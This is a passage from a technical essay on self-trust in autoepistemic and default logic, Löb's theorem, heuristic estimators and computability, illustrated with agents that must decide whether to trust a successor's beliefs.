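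Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (1998), in *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic*, avoid this error by letting the agent leave a question about its beliefs undetermined. The agent starts with every possible world open, and then confirms some worlds as possible and rules out others. At each stage, a statement Bφ has one of three values:

- Bφ is true if φ holds in every world that the agent has not ruled out.
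- Bφ is false if φ fails in some world that the agent has confirmed.
- Otherwise Bφ is undetermined.

In each round, the agent evaluates its premises in every open world. It confirms a world if all the premises are true there and rules it out if any is false. Otherwise, the world stays open. The agent never has to reverse a decision, because later rounds can only settle values that were undetermined.

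For example, the man with no older brother has the premise p→Bp, "if I have an older brother, I believe that I do". At the start, Bp is undetermined.

1. In the world without a brother, the premise is true because its condition is false. He confirms this world. The world with a brother stays open, because the premise there depends on Bp.
2. He has now confirmed a world in which p fails, so Bp is false. This makes the premise false in the world with a brother, and he rules that world out.

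Only the world without a brother remains, so he believes ¬p. He reaches Moore's conclusion without guessing the final belief set and then checking it.

When the process settles every world, as it does here, the result is the agent's only expansion. Otherwise, every expansion contains everything the process classifies as believed and nothing it classifies as not believed.

The process stops early for both the self-supporting premise Bp→p and the paradoxical premise ¬Bp→p. The agent confirms that the world where p is true is possible, since a conditional with a true conclusion is true. It can't settle whether the world where p is false is possible, because that depends on Bp, and Bp depends on whether that world is possible. Both premises therefore lead to the same undetermined state, although the first has two expansions and the second has none.

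*Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*, by Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, develops a second version, the well-founded semantics, that separates these cases. Their later paper explains it as a rule for maximising ignorance. When the process stops, the agent may suppose that some open worlds are possible. If all its premises are then true in those worlds, the agent confirms that they are possible.

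If the premise is Bp→p, the agent supposes that the world without p is possible. Bp is then false, which makes the premise true in that world, so the supposition is consistent and the agent does not believe p. If the premise is ¬Bp→p, the same supposition makes ¬Bp true. Since p is false in that world, the premise is false there, which contradicts the supposition. Under the well-founded semantics, the agent therefore does not hold the self-supporting belief, and the paradoxical one is left undetermined.

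Both versions leave the copier example undetermined, even with Bp→p as a premise. The repairman's arrival follows by ordinary logic, but only through an argument by cases, in which p follows whether I believe it or not. The process evaluates each part of a premise separately, so while Bp is undetermined it can't use the fact that one of the two cases must hold.

Denecker and colleagues describe a variant that lets the agent conclude that the repairman has arrived. The variant rules out a world if the premises fail there under every way of settling the open worlds. It therefore immediately rules out the world without a repairman, because Bp→p fails there if the agent believes p, and ¬Bp→q fails there if it doesn't.

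They consider the choice between these methods largely academic because they know of no reasonable example in the literature that requires an argument by cases about one's own beliefs. Konolige's copier seems to be such an example. If an agent has self-trust among its premises, the choice of method determines whether it accepts a conclusion that nobody has checked.

### The button chain

The procrastination paradox gives a case in which trust affects what the agents do. Number the agents in the endless line 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give each one chance to press the button. Let q(n) be "the button is pressed at step n or later". All the agents have the same beliefs, so one operator B serves for the whole line. There are two premises for each n:

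1. Agent n presses exactly when the agents do not believe q(n+1).
2. q(n) is true exactly when agent n presses or q(n+1) is true.

We start with a shorter list that has premises only for agents 0 to 9. Nothing supports q(10), so the agents don't believe it, and agent 9 presses. They therefore believe q(9), q(8) and so on, and agents 0 to 8 wait. This is the only expansion. If we add the two premises for agent 10, agent 10 presses and agent 9 waits, and each further agent we add likewise presses in place of the one before it.

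If the premises cover every agent, nobody is left to take over the job, and there is no expansion. Suppose some q(n) is not in T. Then q(n+1) isn't in T either, since it implies q(n). The report therefore includes the statement that the agents don't believe q(n+1), so agent n presses and q(n) is in T, which is a contradiction. So T must contain q(n) for every n. But then the report includes Bq(n) for every n, and by premise 1 nobody presses. Premise 2 then requires only that the statements q(n) are all true or all false. Since they could all be false, the premises and the report don't imply any of them, and T fails the test.

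Adding trust in the form Bq(n)→q(n) for every n makes the belief set that failed pass, because each Bq(n) in the report now yields q(n). This is the only expansion. Every agent believes that the button will be pressed at its own step or later, so every agent waits, and nobody ever presses. All the trust premises are false, since the agents believe every q(n) and every q(n) is false. Even a single trust premise would have this effect. If q(5) is true and nobody presses, premise 2 makes every later and earlier q(n) true as well.

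For each step, the agents believe that nobody presses the button at that step, yet they also believe that someone presses it at some step. McGee's theorem led to the same pattern through an artificial self-referential sentence, but the sentences here describe an ordinary plan and contain no self-reference.

Requiring moderately or ideally grounded expansions doesn't prevent this. With a trust premise for every step, each q(n) follows from the premises by ordinary logic:

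| Case | What follows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agents believe q(n+1) | q(n+1), and therefore q(n) | trust and premise 2 |
| The agents do not believe q(n+1) | agent n presses, and therefore q(n) | premises 1 and 2 |

This is the procrastination paradox's argument for waiting, and it has the same form as the argument about the repairman. Strong groundedness excludes it but leaves the agents with no expansion.

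The three-valued process leaves every q(n) undetermined, with or without the trust premises. In the first round, the agents rule out the worlds that violate premise 2. In the other worlds, premise 1 depends on beliefs that are still undetermined, so the agents can't confirm any of those worlds. The world in which nobody ever presses also remains possible, so no Bq(n) can be true.

Maximising ignorance doesn't help either. No Bq(n) can become true while the world without a press is still considered possible, so every Bq(n) would have to be false. Every agent would then press in all the worlds considered possible, so every q(n) would be true in all of them. But that would make every Bq(n) true, which is a contradiction.

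The agents' actions then depend on how they treat an undetermined belief. If each agent presses unless it has established q(n+1), agent 0 presses immediately, much as the ZFC agent did. This is a good outcome, but the agents can't predict it. If they added "agent 1 will press" to their beliefs, they would believe q(1), and agent 0 would wait.

François Fages gave a logic program of the same form. For every n, one rule says that q(n) holds if q(n+1) holds, and another says that q(n) holds if the program does not establish q(n+1). In the translation that Denecker and colleagues use, these rules become the premises q(n+1)→q(n) and ¬Bq(n+1)→q(n). Stable models are the counterpart of expansions for logic programs, and this program has none for the same reason that the chain has no expansion. The well-founded semantics leaves every q(n) undetermined.

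The program contains no loop, because q(0) depends on q(1), q(1) depends on q(2), and so on, never returning to an earlier statement. *On abstract F-systems* (2020) makes the same point about Yablo's paradox. A designer who checks only for circular dependence would miss the fault in the chain.

The problem disappears if some agent N is the last and must press. Every world left after the first round then contains a press at step N, so the agents believe q(N) and all the earlier statements. Agents 0 to N−1 wait, and agent N presses. The three-valued process settles every world. There is exactly one expansion, all the beliefs in it are true, and trust premises would add nothing to it. But a line with a last agent doesn't provide the indefinitely tiling trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for.

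### The price of excluding wishful trust

In the three-valued process with separate evaluation, an agent can never come to believe p through the premise Bp→p. The premise rules out a world only if p is false there and the agent already believes p. But the agent believes p only after ruling out every world where p is false, so the premise has no worlds left to rule out. This also holds for the well-founded version, because maximising ignorance only confirms worlds.

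This protects the parent from the wishful expansion in the two-action example. The well-founded semantics yields the cautious expansion even with BW(b)→W(b) as a premise, and the parent approves the successor, just as it would without that premise.

The same protection also rules out beliefs that would be true if held. The patient who forms only grounded beliefs has no opinion about whether she is getting better, so she doesn't become optimistic and doesn't get the benefit of the placebo. Suppose a successor will finish a long plan if it expects to, and will otherwise give up. If it forms only grounded beliefs, it doesn't expect to finish, so it gives up. A parent that can predict this has no reason to build it, although a successor that started out expecting to finish would have been right.

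A designer therefore has to choose between two unsatisfactory kinds of agent. If belief may support itself, or if the agent may argue by cases about its own beliefs, self-trust can lead it to approve a file that nobody has read or can keep a whole line of agents waiting. If the agent must derive every belief from what it has already established, self-trust never lets it approve anything it couldn't have approved otherwise. The second kind is safer, but it can't trust its own reasoning about an action until it has completed that reasoning, which the parent wanted to leave to a successor.

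Groundedness doesn't exclude trust in a better-informed successor, because the premise BₛW(b)→W(b) isn't about the parent's own beliefs.

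## Can trust be a default that is dropped when it leads to contradiction?

Making trust a default is a compromise between self-trust as a fixed premise and strictly grounded belief. The agent would accept each instance of Bφ→φ unless it is inconsistent with the agent's other beliefs, and so would lose only the instances that cause contradictions, such as the one for γ.

### Default rules

Reiter's default logic (1980) uses rules of the form A : M B / C. Such a rule lets an agent infer C if it has established A and if B is consistent with what it believes. In the rule for "most birds can fly", A is "x is a bird", and B and C are both "x can fly".

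An *extension* is a set of beliefs that an agent can reach with these rules. It contains only the premises and whatever follows from them by logic and by the rules that apply. B has to be consistent with the finished extension, so one proposes a set and then checks it, as with Moore's expansions.

Default rules can conflict. Denecker and colleagues give the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. One default is that Republicans are hawks, another is that Quakers are doves, and nobody is both. Nixon is a hawk in one extension and a dove in the other. Denecker and colleagues think it more rational to apply neither default, since at least one must be wrong about him and both may be. If all Quakers were Republicans, the default about Quakers would be more specific and should take priority, but a designer would have to build that ranking into the rules.

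A trust default has no condition A, and its B and C are both the instance of trust Bφ→φ, so the rule is M(Bφ→φ) / (Bφ→φ). Its effect depends on whose conclusions the agent trusts.

### Trust in a fixed theory

Suppose the agent trusts proofs in a fixed theory T, so the instances are □φ→φ. Suppose also that T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. Every instance is then true. The agent starts from true premises and can only add true instances, so it never refutes one. All the defaults therefore apply, and the only extension is T plus the whole self-trust schema for T.

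These defaults take the agent only one step, from T₀ to T₁. Because □ still refers to proofs in T₀, the agent has gained no trust in T₁. A second set of defaults, about proofs in T₁, would lead to T₂. Since the agent never drops a default, it could have adopted the schema as a list of axioms with the same result.

The policy works badly if T is consistent but unsound. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. T proves that PA proves every sentence, and therefore that T does too, so T proves □φ for every φ. Within T, the instance □φ→φ is then equivalent to φ, and the agent accepts φ whenever φ is consistent with everything else it accepts. If T neither proves nor refutes φ, one extension contains φ and another contains ¬φ. Checking T for consistency would not reveal the problem, because T is consistent.

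### Trust in the agent's own conclusions

An agent that wants a successor as strong as itself needs to trust everything it ends up believing, including beliefs that depend on the trust defaults. We therefore let B refer to the finished extension and give the agent positive introspection.

Let ψ be any sentence that the premises leave open. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence δ for which δ ↔ (Bδ→ψ) is provable. This is the sentence L from the proof of Löb's theorem, with B in place of □. If the agent accepts trust in δ, it believes each of these lines:

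| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ↔ (Bδ→ψ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Bδ→δ | trust default |
| 3 | Bδ→ψ | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | δ | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | Bδ | positive introspection on 4 |
| 6 | ψ | 3 and 5 |

To see why line 3 holds, assume Bδ. Line 2 then gives δ, line 1 gives Bδ→ψ, and ψ follows from this and Bδ. There is also a sentence δ′ for which δ′ ↔ (Bδ′→¬ψ) is provable, and the same six steps lead from trust in δ′ to ¬ψ.

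In the two-action example, ψ can be W(b), "copying from the file would work". The parent can then come to believe W(b), or its negation, without learning anything about the file. Both beliefs occur in genuine extensions, as the following construction shows:

1. Take any situation that fits the parent's premises, and imagine that in this situation the parent believes every sentence. Let E contain all the sentences that would then be true.
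2. E is consistent, settles every question and contains Bφ for every φ.
3. If ψ is in E, so is its δ, because ψ implies Bδ→ψ. E therefore doesn't refute trust in δ, and the six lines derive ψ. So everything in E has a derivation.
4. Any instance of trust that E doesn't refute is already in E, so the defaults add nothing further, and E is an extension.

Every complete description of a situation that fits the premises gives an extension in this way. In some, the file contains the right numbers and the parent approves the successor. In others, the parent is certain that the successor will copy wrong numbers.

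In every extension, the parent believes either ψ or ¬ψ, for any sentence ψ. If it accepts trust in δ, it believes ψ. If it refutes that trust, it believes Bδ and ¬δ, and so it believes ¬ψ, which ¬δ implies.

The sentence γ, "I do not believe this sentence", causes a further problem. Trust in γ leads to a contradiction, so a consistent extension has to refute that trust and therefore contains Bγ and ¬γ. By positive introspection it also contains B¬γ. The agent therefore believes that it believes both γ and ¬γ, although it only believes ¬γ. If we add the premise that its beliefs never conflict in this way, there is no extension, because under Reiter's definition a default applies unless the extension refutes it, even when applying it leads to a contradiction.

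A designer could use a more careful test, in which the agent goes through the instances of trust in some order and accepts one only if everything that would then follow, including by introspection, is consistent. The agent can then drop trust in γ. But if it reaches δ before δ′, it still accepts trust in δ, because W(b) is consistent with the premises, and then rejects trust in δ′. If it reaches δ′ first, it ends up believing ¬W(b). Whether the parent thinks the file is safe to use therefore depends only on the order. One can sometimes rank defaults about people by how specific they are, but δ and δ′ differ only by a negation, which is no reason to put either first.

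Leaving out artificial sentences such as δ doesn't always help. If the agent also accepts distribution and axiom 4 for B as general principles, Löb's theorem applies, and the agent can conclude W(b) from the ordinary instance BW(b)→W(b). For such an agent, trusting φ unless that is inconsistent amounts to believing φ unless that is inconsistent.

A cautious agent could believe only what all its extensions share. But if φ is a belief-free sentence that doesn't follow from the premises, then φ is false in some situation that fits them. The extension built from that situation contains both Bφ and ¬φ, so the extensions don't all share trust in φ. Under Reiter's definition, the cautious agent therefore trusts itself about φ only if φ already follows from its premises, which leaves it no better off than the proof-based parent.

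### The same problem for truth

Philosophers have considered a similar policy for truth. The instances of Alfred Tarski's schema are the sentences of the form "φ is true if and only if φ", and the liar paradox shows that we can't accept all of them. According to *Maximally Consistent Sets of Instances of Naïve Comprehension* (Incurvati and Murzi, 2014), Paul Horwich once suggested keeping a maximal consistent set of instances, which is a consistent set to which we can't add another instance without contradiction.

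McGee (1992) showed in *Maximal consistent sets of instances of Tarski's schema (T)* that there are several incompatible sets of this kind. Under minimal assumptions, no program can list the axioms of any of them.

A variant of δ shows why there are so many. Choose δ so that δ ↔ ("δ is true" ↔ ψ) is provable. Then δ and "δ is true" have the same truth value exactly when ψ holds, so the schema's instance for δ is equivalent to ψ. Since ψ can be any sentence, choosing instances of the schema only for their consistency is no different from choosing arbitrary sentences on that basis. Self-trust is only one direction of the schema's biconditional, with belief in place of truth, which is why the derivation for belief also needed positive introspection.

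McGee concludes that the requirement of a maximal consistent set is "both too weak and too strong". It is too strong because nobody could construct a theory that meets it, and too weak because, even if we had such a theory, we would have no reason to think that it captured what is useful about the notion of truth. The second objection is stronger for an agent, because a maximal set of trust instances can be consistent and still permit copying the wrong numbers.

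Christensen (2016), in *McGee on Horwich*, replies that Horwich's theory escapes the criticism because it concerns propositions rather than sentences. An agent that stores its beliefs as sentences and refers to them by code number can't use this defence.

### Trust as a rule of inference

So far the agent has accepted trust as a conditional, which it can also use when it reasons from a supposition. A weaker default, Bₛφ : M φ / φ, would apply only once the agent has established that its successor believes φ. If φ is also consistent with the agent's other beliefs, the agent infers φ. This rule suits an assistant that reports its results one at a time.

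Default trust doesn't suit a successor that acts on its own. The parent knows the successor will take some action that the successor believes would work, but doesn't know which one. Denecker and colleagues describe the same limitation with a man called Boris, who is either Swedish or Japanese. Most Swedes are blond and most Japanese have black hair, so it is sensible to conclude that Boris's hair is blond or black. But neither default applies, because the agent hasn't established which he is. Someone has to add a combined rule for "Swedish or Japanese". The parent would likewise need a rule that covers all the successor's possible actions at once, and that rule would state the trust the parent was trying to justify.

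### An estimator that weighs arguments

The most favourable case for trust as a default comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a statement and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess at the statement's probability. It can also estimate quantities. The arguments needn't be proofs, and a new one can move the estimate in either direction. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof.

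One example is estimating the number of twin primes, meaning how many numbers x up to N have both x and x + 2 prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know nothing about how the two events are related, we can presume they are independent and guess N/(ln N)². Someone may then point out that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Together, this and the other known corrections raise the guess by about 30%. The first guess would be the same for x and x + 1, but we have to drop it once we notice that one of the two is always even.

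Self-trust matters when an estimator sees an argument showing only that a second argument exists, which would make it consider X likely. If the estimator trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X without seeing the second argument. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding an explicit rule to this effect. They think Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, because the estimator takes the existence of the argument as a reason to believe X but needn't give high probability to the conditional "if such an argument exists, then X". The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem needs that conditional at line 9, where "φ is provable" is still only a supposition.

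They illustrate how much the rule might achieve with the consistency of ZFC:

1. ZFC proves that, for every finite set of its axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that this set is consistent.
2. The estimator counts the existence of each proof as a reason, so it considers each finite set almost certainly consistent.
3. There are only countably many finite sets, so it considers it almost certain that all of them are consistent. A contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is almost certainly consistent too.

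If someone later found a contradiction, the estimate would fall. So, unlike a proof-based agent, an agent using the rule could act on "for every n, T proves φ(n)", the weakened form of coherent quantified belief.

But nobody knows whether a suitable estimator exists. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs, and know of no estimator with all six. The estimator they describe in detail can give a negative estimate for the average of a squared quantity. They call their discussion of self-trust speculative and advise most readers to skip it.

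They do use a self-referential sentence to prove that no estimator can become certain of every true sentence and stay certain whatever further arguments it receives. Consider a sentence that amounts to "the estimator never becomes permanently certain of this sentence". If the estimator does become permanently certain of it, the sentence is false, and the estimator can't also be certain of its true negation. If it doesn't, the sentence is true, so there is a true sentence of which the estimator never becomes permanently certain. They hope for a weaker property, that no true sentence ends up with a probability of zero that further arguments can't raise, and they know of no self-referential sentence that rules this out. They expect the estimates for some such sentences to swing back and forth forever.

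### A second route for Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can still cause problems without the conditional that Christiano and colleagues avoid. An argument for X is *strong* if it brings the estimate for X to at least 0.9. Suppose the self-trust rule gives full weight to the existence of arguments, so that a proof in T that a strong argument for X exists is itself a strong argument for X. Let S be the sentence "a strong argument for X exists".

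1. If T proves S, then by the rule this proof is a strong argument for X, so S is true.
2. T can verify step 1 from the estimator's program, so T proves □S→S.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves S.
4. By the rule, the proof of S is a strong argument for X.

X can be any claim on which the estimator is open to argument. So there is a strong argument that copying from the file would work and another that it wouldn't. The estimator can weigh these arguments against each other, so they don't create a contradiction. But learning that a strong argument for X exists gives the estimator no evidence for X, because one exists for every such X.

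The rule could give less weight to an argument that the estimator hasn't seen. Christiano and colleagues ask only that learning that the argument exists change the estimate, which leaves room for a discount. Suppose a proof that some argument reaches 0.95 brings the estimate only to 0.9. Step 1 then fails. But a parent that acts when its estimate reaches 0.9 now needs a successor that acts only at 0.95. With the same discount at each step, the next successor would need certainty, and the line of successors would end there.

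The series of standards has to end, just as the ladder of theories does, even if the discounts shrink so that the standards run 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on. Suppose the series were endless, and let S be "for every standard in this series, there is an argument for X that meets it". If T proves S, then for each standard T proves that some argument for X meets the next higher one. By the rule, that proof is itself an argument for X that meets the original standard, so S is true. T can verify this reasoning too, so by Löb's theorem it proves S for every X.

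How somebody selected an argument also matters. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator has no information about them, so it estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the valid argument has made the estimate worse. Somebody who wants to mislead the estimator can choose such arguments, and Christiano and colleagues show that a debate between two opposed sides doesn't reliably correct this. A successor that searches for actions it can support is also selecting arguments, and a parent that knows only that a supporting argument exists can't tell what the search passed over. To correct for this, the parent would need beliefs about how the successor selected the argument, but a heuristic estimator of this kind doesn't take selection into account.

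### Later work on estimators

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Knowing nothing about the 20 digits, the estimator should guess 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5. But before it sees the proof, the estimator should expect its later guess to be 90, because if it expected a higher one, it should raise its guess now.

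This is a form of trust in one's better-informed later self. But as the paper points out, a designer could meet the requirement "by fiat", with a special case in the program for questions about the estimator's own output. The estimator would then agree with its later self even if both were inaccurate. The paper therefore also considers accuracy, which requires an average error of zero over a known range of problems. For one such problem, it shows that computing a simple (linear) accurate estimator is #P-hard, which makes an efficient method very unlikely.

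ARC has since taken up the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). ARC believes, but doesn't claim to have proved, that every network has a short explanation that makes this possible. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for sufficiently wide, untrained networks with random weights. It reaches a given accuracy with substantially less computation than random sampling, both in theory and in experiments. The method works directly from the network's weights, so it doesn't require deciding how much to trust an unseen argument.

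## Can such an agent be computed, and can its predecessor check it?

Moore's definition describes a finished, infinite set of beliefs. A parent that wants its successor to have such a set has to write a program that produces it, and the parent should be able to check the result.

### A finite list of premises

If there are finitely many premises and no arithmetic, a program can find every expansion, because each one is determined by marking every statement Bφ that occurs in the premises as true or false. A marking gives an expansion if the premises and the marks together imply φ for every Bφ marked true and for no Bφ marked false. Eiter and Gottlob (1992) use this test, which they take from Ilkka Niemelä, in *Reasoning with Parsimonious and Moderately Grounded Expansions*. The two-action parent's premises contain BW(a) and BW(b), so there are four possible markings. Only the one with BW(a)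 true and BW(b) false passes.

There are 2ⁿ ways to mark n such statements. Each test also requires checking whether one formula follows from others, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how many searches of this kind are nested. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ has the form "is there an x such that, for every y, …?", such as whether some move in a game beats every reply. A problem in the class Π₂ᴾ has the reverse order, "for every x, is there a y such that …?" A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can quickly be translated into it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

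Gottlob had already shown that deciding whether a formula is in some expansion is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and that deciding whether it is in all of them is Π₂ᴾ-complete. These problems can be harder for stricter kinds of expansion. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. An expansion is parsimonious if no other expansion of the same premises has fewer beliefs about the world.

| Kind of expansion | Is there one? | Is φ in some? | Is φ in all? |
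|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ |
| Iterative | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ |
| Parsimonious | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |
| Moderately grounded | Σ₃ᴾ | Σ₃ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |

The classes with a 3 have one more nested search, because minimality requires ruling out every smaller set of beliefs. For moderately grounded expansions, this extra search isn't needed if each premise is an "or" of a B-free formula and statements of the form Bφ or ¬Bφ, with no B inside another. The two-action premises can all be written this way.

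Checking a successor's marks is easier than finding them. If the successor hands them over, the parent can confirm them with one logical test for each statement Bφ, plus one more test for each belief about the world. But one set of marks isn't enough to establish that a belief is in *all* expansions, and checking that a given expansion is parsimonious is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Neither limit is a serious obstacle when the list of premises is short.

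### Why no program can list the beliefs

Once the agent accepts arithmetic, even unlimited computing time is not enough. Let T be a consistent stable set that contains the axioms of PA. B can still be Moore's operator, so T need not contain γ. Suppose some program lists the members of T.

1. To find out whether φ is in T, run the program until it lists Bφ or ¬Bφ. One of them must appear, because T has both kinds of introspection, and it is correct because T is consistent.
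2. So there is a program D that correctly answers "yes" or "no" for every sentence.
3. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence δ of plain arithmetic for which PA proves δ ↔ "D answers no to δ".
4. If D answers yes, δ is in T. But PA can verify D's finite computation, so it proves ¬δ, and T is inconsistent.
5. If D answers no, PA can verify that too, so it proves δ. Then δ is in T, and D's answer was wrong.

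Both answers are impossible, so there is no such program. A program can list the theorems of PA by searching for proofs, because it never has to report that a sentence has none. An agent with negative introspection does have to report which sentences it doesn't believe. Negative introspection, which gives the agent its self-trust, therefore also prevents any program from listing the agent's beliefs without ever removing an entry.

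### Guessing and revising

A program may still reach T in a weaker sense. It gives each sentence a provisional answer, which it may revise only finitely many times. Logicians call the sets that a program can reach in this way Δ⁰₂. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* gives the example of provability. The program starts with "no", searches for a proof and switches to "yes" if it finds one. It changes its answer at most once, but no general method can tell whether the change is still to come, since such a method would decide which sentences are provable.

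If the premises are consistent, do not contain B and can be listed by a program, as the axioms of PA can, their only expansion is a set of this kind. Marek and Truszczyński describe the expansion as a series of levels: first the consequences of the premises, then statements about belief in these, then statements about belief in those statements, and so on. The result is not obvious, because computing each level seems to require the complete results of an infinite search at the level below.

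But any single sentence contains only finitely many statements Bφ. The program can start with an innermost one and check whether φ follows from the premises. It replaces Bφ with 0 = 0 if it does and with 0 = 1 if it does not, then works outwards. This leaves a sentence without B, which the agent believes exactly when it follows from the premises. Each step searches for a proof and gives a provisional answer that changes at most once. When an inner answer changes, the program redoes the outer ones. There are finitely many steps, so the final answer eventually stops changing.

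The agent can keep its self-trust throughout. At first it accepts Bφ→φ because it accepts ¬Bφ. If the program later finds a proof of φ, the agent still accepts Bφ→φ, now because it accepts φ.

Premises can contain B as long as they include only finitely many different statements Bφ and apply B only to complete sentences. The program can then go through all the ways to mark these statements. For each way, it has finitely many questions to answer about what follows from what, and its provisional answers all eventually stop changing. So the two-action parent can accept all of PA, and the program will still arrive at the parent's beliefs by guessing and revising.

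### What trial and error cannot reach

Robert Jeroslow's *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (1975) studies theories of this kind in general and calls them experimental logics. Hájek's *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977) presents them as models of human reasoning by trial and error, in which some axioms are deleted and others added over time. At each moment, a program determines which sentences the agent accepts. An experimental logic is convergent if the agent eventually accepts permanently every sentence that it accepts infinitely often. The sets of permanent beliefs of convergent logics are exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets. Jeroslow calls these beliefs "stable", but "settled" avoids confusion with stable sets.

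Jeroslow proved that if the settled beliefs of a convergent logic are consistent, closed under logic and include PA, they omit some true sentence of the form "for every n, P(n)", where a finite computation can check P(n) for each n. For a short proof, let r be a sentence equivalent to "from some time on, I never accept r", and suppose that the settled beliefs include every true sentence of the form "for every n, P(n)".

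- If the agent settles on r at time t, then "at every time after t, I accept r" is a true sentence of this form, so the agent believes it. But it contradicts r, which the agent also believes.
- If the agent settles against r at time t, then "at every time after t, I do not accept r" is true, so the agent believes it. But r follows from it, so the agent believes r after all.

The missing truth is about the agent's own beliefs. The agent has permanently settled its view on r but can never conclude that it has. Kikuchi and Kurahashi (2017), in *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for Σn-Definable Theories of Arithmetic*, prove a more general theorem that also covers consistent theories whose theorems are the sentences the agent accepts again and again, even if it never stops wavering.

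Jeroslow's theorem shows what can happen when infinitely many premises mention belief. Applied to computer programs, Moore's premise about the older brother becomes "if program p halts, I believe that it halts". This is true of an agent that accepts PA, because PA can verify any computation that ends. If p never halts, the agent does not believe that it halts, and so correctly concludes that it doesn't.

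Suppose the agent has one such premise for every program. Every true sentence of the form "for every n, such-and-such holds of n" amounts to the claim that a search for a counterexample never halts. The agent therefore believes every such sentence, and by Jeroslow's theorem no program can reach the agent's beliefs by guessing and revising. The premises are easy to list, and they have exactly one expansion.

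Premises can be harder still. For each sentence φ of arithmetic, let the letter t(φ) stand for "φ is true", and take these premises:

- t(φ), for each true equation φ, such as 2 + 6 = 8;
- ¬Bt(φ) → t(¬φ);
- Bt(φ) ∧ Bt(ψ) → t(φ∧ψ);
- for each sentence "for every n, φ(n)", a letter c for "there is a counterexample", with the premises ¬Bt(φ(n)) → c for each n, and ¬Bc → t(for every n, φ(n)).

Each premise refers only to beliefs already settled by simpler sentences, so there is only one expansion. It contains t(φ) exactly when φ is true. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths. The Δ⁰₂ sets are those a program can compute if it may revise each answer finitely many times. Every Δ⁰₂ set is definable in arithmetic, so even a program of this kind cannot compute the agent's beliefs.

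In predicate logic, one premise can stand for infinitely many, as in "for every action x, the successor does x only if I believe that x would work", where the quantifier reaches into the belief operator and x ranges over standard names. This premise causes no trouble in the register problem, because ordinary arithmetic determines whether each pair of numbers works. But if a designer allows premises of this form, there is no general guarantee that any program can reach the resulting beliefs.

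### Theories that assert their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies to theories whose axioms a program can list. Some theories that a program can reach only by revising what it accepts do prove their own consistency. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, credit Jeroslow with an example. Two other examples show that such theories can fail different conditions of Löb's theorem. In both, Bφ is now a formula of arithmetic that means "I settle on φ".

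The first, which uses an idea of Solomon Feferman's, is an agent that corrects itself. It takes the axioms of PA in a fixed order. If it ever finds that the first k axioms lead to a contradiction, it gives up the k-th and all later ones. It can then argue as follows:

1. A contradiction in my settled beliefs would use only finitely many axioms, all of them among the first k for some k, where the k-th is one that I keep.
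2. The first k axioms would then lead to a contradiction, and I would have given up the k-th.
3. So my settled beliefs are consistent.

PA can carry out this argument. If PA is consistent, the agent never gives up an axiom, and its settled beliefs are exactly the theorems of PA. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the agent cannot prove that it will keep all its axioms.

This agent satisfies distribution and necessitation. Necessitation holds because if the agent believes φ, its proof uses only the first k axioms for some particular k, and PA can prove that these are consistent. The agent does not satisfy axiom 4, Bφ→BBφ. Each time it believes something, it can conclude that it does, but it cannot prove that this holds for all its beliefs.

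The second example, from Chao and Seraji, is a theory that proves or disproves every sentence in its language. The construction lists all sentences, with "PA is consistent" first, and goes through them in order. It accepts each sentence if it is consistent with PA and everything accepted so far, and otherwise accepts its negation. Since the theory includes "PA is consistent", it can prove that this procedure never produces a contradiction.

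What fails here is necessitation. Let g be equivalent to "I do not settle on g". The theory contains either g or ¬g:

| The theory contains | It also contains | Self-trust fails for |
|---|---|---|
| g | "I do not settle on g" | ¬g |
| ¬g | "I settle on g" | g |

In the first row, necessitation would add "I settle on g", which contradicts what the theory already contains. The theory also proves that it settles every question, so it contains both g and "I settle on ¬g", which together refute "if I settle on ¬g, then ¬g". In the second row, necessitation would add "I settle on ¬g", and the theory would then imply that it is inconsistent. In both cases the theory is wrong about which sentences it contains.

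The theory is also wrong about ordinary numbers. By Jeroslow's theorem, no complete Δ⁰₂ theory that extends PA contains every true sentence of the form "for every n …", as Salehi and Seraji (2015) note in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*. Because the theory is complete, it contains the negation of any such sentence it lacks, which falsely states that a counterexample exists.

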